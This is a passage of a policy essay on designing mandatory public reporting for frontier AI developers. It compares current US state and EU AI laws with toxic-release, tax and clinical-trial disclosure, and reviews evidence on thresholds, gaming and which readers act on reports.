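# Designing mandatory public reporting for frontier AI developers: lessons from tax, pollution and clinical trial disclosure

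## What disclosure mandates are and what frontier developers must report now

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report specified facts in a specified form to the public, a regulator or both. Company accounts, nutrition labels and public lists of factory emissions all come from such mandates. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that impose such mandates on frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (the model's training compute). The European Union's AI Act has imposed similar duties since August 2025.

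### How a mandate to disclose differs from other rules

Licensing is the form of regulation most similar to a disclosure mandate, but it requires a company to get permission before it acts, and an official can refuse. A drug maker, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Under a disclosure mandate, a company may go ahead once it has reported, even if the report is alarming. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has a requirement that resembles licensing. Under the text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), from 1 January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But this is closer to registering a business than to licensing a product, since the statement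 covers the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and officials have no stated power to reject it because a model looks dangerous.

A safety standard regulates conduct directly, for example by capping the lead in drinking water or requiring seat belts in cars. A pure disclosure mandate requires only reporting, so a factory under one can release as much of a chemical as other laws allow if it reports the amount. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mixes the two a little. Under the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The developer decides most of what the framework commits it to.

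A company that reports voluntarily chooses whether to publish, what to include and when to stop. Several AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, as the California legislature acknowledged in the findings that open SB 53. But the legislature objected that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and concluded that the state needed mandatory, standardized and objective reports. New York's legislature adopted the same finding almost word for word.

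John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma in which a legislature that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm. On this account, SB 53 is a way to collect evidence for later policy. Politics probably also helps explain why legislatures chose disclosure over stronger tools. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

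### Three older mandates

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, owned by the same American parent, Union Carbide, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Section 313 created the Toxics Release Inventory, the US public register of toxic chemicals released by industrial facilities. A facility must file if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and in a given year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. These figures are reporting thresholds, the sizes or quantities above which a duty to report applies. The Environmental Protection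 Agency (EPA) has set much lower quantity thresholds for some chemicals that persist in the environment. The facility files a separate form for each chemical by 1 July of the next year, listing the pounds released into air, water and land and the pounds sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Since a 1990 act, the form has also covered recycling and efforts to reduce waste at the source. Facilities may use reasonable estimates because the act does not require them to install monitors. The forms go to the EPA and the state, and the EPA puts the data online, where anyone can look up a single plant.

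Country-by-country reporting began because tax officials could see the accounts of a multinational's local subsidiary but not how the group spread its profits around the world, so they could not easily tell whether it was booking them where tax was low. In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules, agreed with the G20 on a standard report for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. For each country, the group reports its revenue, profit before tax, tax paid, tax accrued, number of employees, tangible assets and a few other items, and it lists its subsidiaries. The parent company normally files the report with its home tax authority, which shares it with tax authorities in other countries where the group operates, and all of them must keep it confidential. A 2013 EU law had already made banks publish a similar breakdown. A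 2021 directive extended public reporting to other large groups, including foreign ones with a sizeable presence in the EU, for financial years that begin on or after 22 June 2024. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year must therefore publish their first reports no later than the end of December 2026. The public version contains fewer items than the confidential one and requires separate figures only for EU member states and countries on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. A company may combine its figures for all other countries in a single line, known as a residual category.

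ClinicalTrials.gov is a public database where researchers enter a clinical trial's plan before it starts and its results afterwards. The US National Library of Medicine opened it in 2000, under a 1997 law that covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases but did not require results. Disputes over drug companies' unpublished trials, including trials of antidepressants in children and teenagers, later drew attention to selective reporting, the practice of publishing favourable results and leaving out the rest. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then widened the duty to register and added a duty to report results. It applies to most trials of drugs and medical devices under the agency's authority, apart from the earliest and smallest studies. The trial's sponsor usually files, but can delegate this to the lead investigator. The plan is due within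 21 days of the first participant's enrolment and includes the study's design, intended size and primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial is designed to measure. Results are generally due within a year of the last measurement of that outcome. They cover who took part, who dropped out, the findings for each planned outcome and any adverse events. Some sponsors can delay them, for instance while a product awaits its first approval. The registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can check whether a sponsor changed the primary outcome.

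### Granularity, comparability, gaming and real effect

Granularity is how finely a report is broken down, for example by country, chemical, model or test. Suppose a company reports €10 billion of profit worldwide. A breakdown by country might show €4 billion of that profit in a place where the company has twelve employees.

Comparability is whether the same number means the same thing across companies and years. Two developers can both report 2 × 10^26 operations but have used different amounts of computing if one counts only the main training run and the other also counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks or behaviour.

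Gaming means making reports look better, or escaping the duty to report, without improving the underlying conduct. A plant that uses 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent each year could replace half of it with a second listed solvent that is just as toxic. It would then fall below the 10,000-pound reporting threshold for both solvents and would not have to report either.

A real effect is a change in the conduct or outcome itself, rather than in the reports. If a plant installs a condenser and emits less benzene, that is a real effect. If its engineers switch to an estimating method that happens to give a lower figure, the register may show the same fall even though emissions have not changed.

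### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

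A large developer publishes two kinds of document. The first is the framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The developer must review the framework at least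 once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The second document is a transparency report, due before or at the same time as the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Evaluations, the tests that developers use to judge a model's risks, enter the public record through these summaries. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already release with a model. Developers do not have to publish the amount of training compute, although California uses it to decide who must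 report.

Other information goes only to the state. Under AGORA's text of the law, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers a short list of serious events, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These filings are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on incidents.

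The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish the basic transparency report. New York and Illinois worded their main penalty clauses the same way.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but an amendment introduced in January 2026 replaced its text with one that closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the signed amendment as the law's final version. The two states' laws differ most in the time allowed for incident reports. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial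 Services, which can write rules and may consider adding reporting requirements. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if ownership or other material facts change, and they share the cost of running the system. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, according to the codified section published by the New York State Senate.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise requires the same documents as California and sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York, though the 72 hours start only when the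 developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The version the state Senate passed also required machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which the California and New York texts do not. The framework and audit requirements take effect a year after the others.

In all three states, a developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule once the state has designated that rule as equivalent to its own. In New York, the developer must still send the state a copy of each report.

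The European system covers more models and sends more of the information to the regulator. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must publish a summary of the content they trained on.

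The Act states many of these duties broadly, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, before putting a model on the European market, a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within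 60 days after that.

The table gives the position in December 2026, including the New York and Illinois duties that begin in the new year.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
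| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models, with the main safety duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
| **What is published** | Framework; transparency report for each model, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | As in California, with a more detailed framework; the state lists developers that have filed disclosure statements | As in California; also a summary of the audit, a redacted audit report and the state's list of filers | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |
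| **What goes only to government** | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As in California; also contact details in the disclosure statement | As in New York | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documentation on request |
| **Deadlines** | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk; internal-use summaries normally every three months | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement renewed every two years | As in New York, but disclosure statement renewed every year; audit documents published within 30 days of receipt | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold; model report before market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
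| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It contains commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

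## Deciding who is supposed to act on the reports

A disclosure mandate changes a company's conduct only if somebody reads the reports and acts differently because of them, in a way that gives the company a reason to change. For example, a diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window eats next door, and the owner keeps losing customers until the kitchen improves. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil described this chain in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, after studying 18 transparency policies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their account and includes the condition that the company's response must serve the policy's original goal.

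Families living near a plant faced an obstacle at every step in using the Toxics Release Inventory. The form listed the pounds of each chemical released, but they wanted to know whether the air was safe. When the first figures came out in 1989, families had to get a paper copy or wait for a newspaper to print them. A family that learned it lived beside a large polluter could get away only by selling its house, and the plant lost nothing from the sale.

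California's legislature mostly left unstated who was meant to read the AI reports it required. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* infers that SB 53 relies on investors and customers to abandon bad actors, stakeholders to demand reform, and companies to comply to protect their reputations. Researchers have tested whether several of these groups act on the reports required by the older mandates, with mixed results.

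### Investors and state officials

Investors look like a promising audience because they can sell shares within seconds of bad news, and managers watch the share price. Economists use event studies to test whether investors reacted to news. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict the return for the day the news came out, and subtract that prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

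Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, applied this method to the first release of inventory data in June 1989. He found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and that the shares of reporting companies had negative abnormal returns. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. If both results hold, publication changed companies' conduct through its effect on their share prices.

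*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) identified a problem with this evidence. The usual calculation treats each company's abnormal return as an independent observation, but the government published every company's figures on the same day, and shares in one industry often move together for reasons unrelated to pollution. For example, oil shares did unusually well around the 1990 release, but OPEC announced a price increase the same day. Fifty share prices that move together because of one piece of news are closer to one observation than to fifty, and counting them as fifty makes chance movements look significant.

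Bui's sample had about 50 oil companies that reported to the inventory each year and 30 to 35 that did not. By the usual method, the reporting companies lost about 0.7% on the day the inventory was first published. She then treated them as a single portfolio, so that a shared movement counted once. Returns differed significantly from zero on only four of the 50 days she examined, and two of those four returns were positive. Chance alone would produce two or three significant days. Companies whose reported releases rose from the year before did no worse than those whose reported releases fell.

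Bui studied only the oil industry, so investors may still have reacted in others. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that market reactions differed among them. But Bui's criticism applies to the method used in Hamilton's study and in Konar and Cohen's, so I would not rely on those results to design a mandate that depends on investors' reactions.

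Refineries did get cleaner over these years, and Bui's data suggest that state governments were one reason. Refineries were cleaner in states that set a numerical goal for cutting the listed chemicals, anywhere from 10% to 70%. Those in states that only required extra reporting or offered technical help, tax incentives and grants were no cleaner than those in states that added nothing to the federal inventory. Bui estimates that moving an average refinery from a state with no programme of its own to one with a numerical goal would cut its toxic releases, relative to its capacity, by 86%.

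An effect that large calls for caution. The states that set goals began with the dirtiest refineries, which had the most to cut, although Bui allowed for the starting level. Ordinary air-pollution rules were also pushing toxic releases down. Still, state programmes that only added reporting made no detectable difference, while those in which officials had the figures and were willing to set a goal apparently did.

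### Neighbours

Congress named the 1986 act for the community's right to know, so the people living near a plant were the most obvious readers of the reports it required. House prices are one way to test whether they learned anything, because buyers who discover that a plant is dirtier than they thought should pay less for a house near it.

Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, used price indexes built from repeat home sales to test whether Toxics Release Inventory data affected house prices in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992. Neither the first release of the data nor later falls in reported emissions had a significant effect. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a price gain of more than 0.5% from even a large fall in emissions. The result was the same in places where many people read newspapers, which were probably how most households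 heard about the inventory.

A later study did find a reaction, but only very close to the largest polluters. In 1998 the EPA extended the inventory to seven more industries, including coal and oil power plants, and published their first figures in 2000. The plants were already polluting, so the main change was the new information. *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, 2024) found that house prices fell only within half a mile of facilities that reported more than 100 tons of emissions. In a 2018 draft, Moulton and colleagues put the fall at about 8%, relative to homes more than five miles away. They suggest that earlier studies found nothing because the inventory's original figures were much smaller. Moving house is expensive, so a household may not respond until the news is far worse than it expected.

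Even this positive result covers only part of the chain. Buyers read the news and paid less, but the loss fell on the homeowners. Bui and Mayer point out that a manufacturer may not care about falling property values nearby, and may even gain if it wants cheap land for expansion. Residents would have to organize to put pressure on the plant, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the others. Emissions in Massachusetts did fall, but Bui and Mayer found no link between how much they fell and a community's ability or willingness to organize.

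### Press and campaigners

Journalists and campaign groups can do some of this organizing. They can turn a table of figures into a ranking, and a company may change course just to avoid being at the top. Two political scientists used the EU's 2021 directive on public country-by-country reporting to test whether companies would respond to that prospect before publishing anything.

Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, compared listed European companies above the directive's €750 million revenue threshold with smaller ones, before and after the EU announced the deal in 2021. For the financial years 2019 to 2023, they measured each company's effective tax rate, the cash tax it paid worldwide as a share of pre-tax profit. They left out technology and media companies, because several countries were changing their digital taxes at the time, and consumer businesses,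 because of the pandemic.

Soffe and Incerti found no clear effect across all the remaining industries that the directive covers. The estimated rise in effective tax rates was between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points, and in most versions of the analysis it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But rates rose by 5 to 8 points in energy and utilities, and in real estate, where the European press had been covering scandals heavily. Within these industries, the rise was concentrated among companies that S&P Global scores on environmental, social and governance performance. Soffe and Incerti treat having a score as a sign that a company is sensitive about its reputation. In their broadest European sample, rates rose by 9.7 points at scored energy companies and by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points at unscored ones.

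Other tax changes make these rises hard to attribute. A global minimum tax agreed in the same year used the same €750 million threshold, and several European governments imposed windfall taxes on energy companies in 2022. Soffe and Incerti found similar results when they dropped the companies they could identify as paying windfall taxes. When they added American companies to the comparison group to allow for the minimum tax, the estimated rise for energy companies fell to about 5 points. Pharmaceutical companies were also often in the news, but the rise in their rates appeared only in some samples and seemed to come largely from falling profits. Since the overall effect was close to zero, the evidence for public pressure comes from these two industries alone.

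The study's findings on banks are more surprising. The directive exempts banks because they already publish a less detailed breakdown under the 2013 law, so their reporting duties did not change in 2021. Yet banks with more than €750 million in revenue lowered their effective tax rates by about 7 to 9 percentage points relative to smaller banks. The minimum tax cannot explain this, since it applies to banks too. Soffe and Incerti estimate that the cut cost governments at least €3.9 billion to €6.9 billion a year.

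They argue that campaigners had stopped looking at the banks' taxes. Before 2021, almost all the industry-specific reports on international tax by six leading civil society groups concerned banks. Afterwards the groups turned to energy and real estate. A Transparency International website that had tracked the taxes of Europe's largest banks now links to a gaming platform. Consistent with this, tax rates fell less at banks with more than €5 billion in revenue, which remain famous enough to attract attention, and less at banks that serve consumers than at those that serve businesses.

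The bank estimates cover only the two years after the announcement, when fast-rising interest rates were also changing bank profits and may have affected large and small banks differently. Romania applied the directive early, and about 75 companies have already published reports under its rules. But most of the roughly 6,000 companies covered have until the end of 2026, so it is too soon to know how they will behave once the press has the figures. According to Soffe and Incerti, campaigners' attention is limited and a new mandate can draw it away from companies outside its scope, so they judge the net effect on tax revenue to be ambiguous.

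### The sceptics and the experts

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are sceptical of mandated disclosure in general. According to Shen and colleagues, they argue that most people find the volume of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. For example, an American taking out a home loan may face 50 different disclosure forms, and these forms have not curbed predatory lending.

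Shen and colleagues apply this kind of criticism to laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. They identify three fallacies, each a gap between what lawmakers hope these laws will achieve and what they actually achieve.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's goal and the facts it requires developers to report. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, makes developers state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book learns almost nothing from a yes. She needs a way to look the book up, which no current law requires developers to provide.

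The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone makes sure they disclose accurately. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with nutrition labels, which many advocates of AI transparency treat as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled had labels with inaccurate vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture.

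Disclosure can fail to have an effect even when the information is useful and true. If every good model was trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects to that has no good alternative. Companies can also defeat the purpose of reporting, for example by listing thousands of data sources without indicating which ones matter.

The usual reply is that consumers don't have to read the reports themselves. A bank supervisor, or a journalist with a week to spend, can make sense of 50 forms that would confuse a borrower. Shen and colleagues accept much of this and recommend writing disclosure rules for intermediaries, such as academics, journalists and nonprofits, who can turn complex reports into something other people can use. Bui's evidence on refineries also supports the reply, since state officials seem to have been the readers who mattered there.

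But expert readers have limits too. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few AI specialists, and that even food regulators with large scientific staffs find it too costly to verify many labels. Experts can also do little without some means of acting on what they read. Stanford Law School's article argues that disclosure restrains developers only when lawmakers combine it with enforcement and performance standards, and objects that SB 53 lets a developer release a model that has failed the developer's own safety tests. Bui's comparison of state programmes suggests the same, though it covers only one industry in one period.

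### Who could act on AI reports

The general public is a poor choice of main reader for frontier AI reports, for much the same reason that neighbours were for reports on toxic releases. The harms that SB 53 calls catastrophic would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the developer. Bui observes that a plant's toxic releases do not usually affect its products' usefulness to buyers. Likewise, a bank that buys a coding assistant bears very little of the risk that the same model helps someone build a weapon.

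Five other groups have some leverage over developers. Researchers have not yet tested how any of them respond to AI reports, so the table lists what each would plausibly need to act.

| Reader | How it could act | Compute report | Incident report | Evaluation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulators** | Write rules, investigate, seek penalties | Training compute for each model and how the developer counted it | A full account, including confidential details, while there is still time to respond | Full results, test conditions and the right to ask for more |
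| **Business customers** | Buy elsewhere or demand contract terms | Little direct use | Which product failed, in what kind of use, and whether the developer fixed it | Results for the version on sale, in a form they can compare with rivals' |
| **Insurers** | Raise premiums, set conditions or refuse cover | Little direct use | The number of incidents, their cost, and the amount of use behind them | Results that help to predict losses |
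| **Staff** | Object internally, go to the authorities or resign | The reported figure, to check against internal records | The account that the company filed | The published summary, to check against the results they saw |
| **Researchers** | Find errors, compare companies and publish rankings | Figures for every model, in one format, over several years | Individual cases with enough detail to classify them | Enough about the method to repeat the test |

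Regulators have the most power, and under current American laws they also get the most information. But in California, the Office of Emergency Services has to pass a worrying incident report to the attorney general before it can lead to a lawsuit. New York's new office, which can also write rules, is closer to the position of the state governments in Bui's study, provided it hires people who can interpret what it receives.

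Customers and insurers will see much less. California's annual report on incidents will be anonymized, so a hospital choosing between two developers will not be able to tell which of them had the incidents. An insurer will have the same problem, though it has more reason than a customer to care about harm to strangers if it would have to pay their claims. To set a premium, it would also need a measure of exposure, such as hours of use, to convert the number of incidents into a rate.

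Unlike most of these readers, staff may already know whether a report is true. According to Stanford Law School, SB 53 allows covered employees to go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a substantial danger to public health or safety. If the developer's published framework promises a test before each release and an engineer knows that the company skipped one, she can report a specific broken commitment as well as a general worry.

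Researchers have no direct power over a developer, but they can give the other readers comparisons that those readers would not make themselves. They have little information about compute, because the American laws don't require developers to publish it, and a public evaluation summary may lack the detail needed to repeat the test.

These needs conflict. A regulator may want details of a dangerous capability that nobody should publish, while a customer wants a short result it can compare across companies. Legislators could resolve this by requiring a confidential version and a public one, each written for a named reader and a decision that reader has to make. They should also expect public attention to focus on the best-known developers. Among the exempt banks, those that sold to businesses cut their tax rates most, and an AI developer with few consumers and a low profile may be similarly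 hard to shame. For a company like that, the confidential version probably matters more than the public one.

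## Deciding which companies, and which parts of their business, must report

Once legislators know who should read the reports, they must decide what the reporting duty covers. A size threshold exempts small companies or small sites. A corporate boundary determines whether a parent, its subsidiaries and its foreign affiliates count as one company. Rules on granularity determine which activities a company must report separately and which it may combine into a total. Each choice leaves something out, and the omissions under the older mandates turned out to be large.

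### How much a size threshold can hide

The Toxics Release Inventory's thresholds of 25,000 and 10,000 pounds apply to how much of a chemical a plant handles in a year, but plants report how much they release. If a plant cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 and still lets 4,000 pounds evaporate, it no longer has to report. The register's total then falls by 4,000 pounds, even though the plant's releases haven't changed.

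In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts may come from plants that no longer had to report. Massachusetts suited the study because a state law makes plants publish how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical.

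An earlier draft of the study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), explains the calculation. During the 1990s, plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. In about a third of these cases, the plant answered the optional question about why it had stopped, and two-thirds of those plants said they still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. For the remaining cases, Bennear predicted the reason from the plant's industry, the year, its past releases and how far above the threshold it had been.

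She then had to assume how much the plants below the threshold were releasing. If they released nothing, total releases, including waste sent elsewhere, fell by 54% between 1991 and 1999. If they went on releasing as much as in their last report, the fall was only 31%. The difference of 23 percentage points is about 40% of the reported decline.

The 40% figure is an upper limit. When Bennear counted only the plants that cited the threshold as their reason for not reporting, the threshold could explain at most about 15% of the decline. Releases fell even under her most pessimistic assumption.

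The effect on rankings was larger. When Bennear sorted the plants into four equal groups by their releases, up to 45% of the placements may have been wrong. In her worst case, two-thirds of the plants in the cleanest group did not belong there, compared with a quarter of those in the dirtiest. A published list of the worst polluters is therefore more reliable than a list of the cleanest plants.

The study cannot show how much of this was deliberate avoidance. Plants just above the threshold were the most likely to drop below it, which is consistent with managers aiming for it, but a slightly slow year could also take a plant from using 10,500 pounds to 9,900. The figures also can't be applied to the whole country, because the average Massachusetts plant reported about a seventh of the releases of plants elsewhere.

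Lowering a reporting threshold brings in more companies but raises the total cost of reporting. The EPA lowered its threshold to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and to 100 pounds for lead in 2001, according to Bennear, Baker and colleagues (2008) in *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure*. The number of plants reporting lead more than quadrupled, from 1,997 to 8,444, and the agency estimated the cost of the first year's reporting at $80 million. Plants that had not reported lead the year before added 33.5 million pounds, or about 9%, to the previous total of 374 million. That is a small gain in the national total for the cost, but people living near the added plants could now look up figures that the old threshold had excluded.

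Bennear also suggested putting the Massachusetts question on the federal form, or abolishing the thresholds. An agency official at the 2004 workshop replied that neither would happen. According to EPA's transcript, his office was then considering whether to raise thresholds to reduce paperwork.

### When one owner has both covered and exempt sites

A threshold that applies to each site separately creates a different problem, because one company can own sites above and below it. Since 2010, the EPA has required American sites that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and it publishes the data online. The programme does not limit emissions.

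*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not, from 2004 to 2018. Researchers can see how the exempt plants' emissions changed because the government was already collecting data from power plants of every size, which is unusual among industries. The older data were public but hard to find and use, and the mandatory reporting programme mainly made them more prominent.

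Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% at reporting plants relative to exempt ones. The fall was about 11 percentage points larger at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, which Yang and colleagues attribute to pressure from shareholders. Reporting plants that burned coal or oil were also more likely than exempt ones to switch their main fuel. Natural gas became cheaper over the same years, and the study cannot fully separate that from the effect of reporting.

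The improvement disappeared when Yang and colleagues averaged across all of each company's plants. Emission rates rose by 25% to 56% at exempt plants whose owners also had reporting plants, relative to plants whose owners had none. They concluded that owners had moved emissions to plants outside the programme, and kept that conclusion in the later journal version.

This finding is much less secure than the 7% fall. The comparison group is tiny, since only about 50 of the 744 yearly company records come from owners with no reporting plant, and the 25% estimate is only weakly significant. The sizes are also hard to reconcile, because an exempt plant should emit no more than 25,000 tons a year, while a big coal plant emits millions. Even a 56% rise at exempt plants would offset little of a 7% fall at the large ones. Some shifting may well have happened, but the small sample is probably part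 of the reason the improvement disappeared at company level.

### Thresholds for AI developers

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American laws has the same weakness as the inventory's threshold, because it measures an input rather than the danger readers care about. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt, however capable its model is.

Deliberate avoidance is probably less of a worry here than with solvents. A developer that shrinks a training run to escape the law usually gets a worse model, unless it can get under the limit by choosing which operations to count. A bigger problem is that a fixed threshold misses more models each year, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. California can correct for this when it reviews its definitions each year.

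California's $500 million revenue test would miss a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. The laboratory would be exempt from the requirements for a safety framework and summaries of internal-use risks, and from the main penalty clause. Legislators could cover such companies by adding an alternative test, such as annual spending on computing.

A company can also move in and out of the group of large developers, because California counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. Under the greenhouse gas programme, by contrast, a site that has started to report must continue until its emissions have stayed below 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from dropping its framework after one year of low revenue or the sale of a division.

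Like the power companies, a developer that derives small models from large ones can have both covered and exempt products. It can train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then use that model's answers to train a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. The small model may be nearly as good at many tasks and much cheaper to run, so most customers could end up using it. If its own training took 10^24 operations, it needs no transparency report on a literal reading of the California law. A fine-tuned version of the large model would still be covered, because California adds the operations used for fine-tuning to those of the original training.

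Once a Massachusetts plant crosses a federal threshold for one chemical, the state requires it to report every listed chemical of which it handles more than 10,000 pounds in total, even if the amount it makes or processes is below the federal threshold. An AI law could likewise require a developer with one model above 10^26 operations to report on every model it releases above some lower figure, and on any model trained on a covered model's output. This would not add to the burden on companies that aren't already covered.

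### Subsidiaries and foreign parents

The EU's directive on public country-by-country reporting can place the duty to report on a company that does not have the information. If a multinational's parent is in the EU, the parent must publish the report. If the parent is elsewhere, its medium-sized and large subsidiaries in the EU must publish figures for the whole group. A subsidiary that cannot get those figures from its parent may publish what it has, with a statement explaining the gap.

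Romania applied the directive before any other member state, from the 2023 financial year. Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta (2026) studied the results in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, a report for the EU Tax Observatory. There was no central register, so they searched company websites in several languages and copied figures out of PDFs. They found 164 reports from 144 multinationals, many more than the 75 or so companies that Soffe and Incerti mention.

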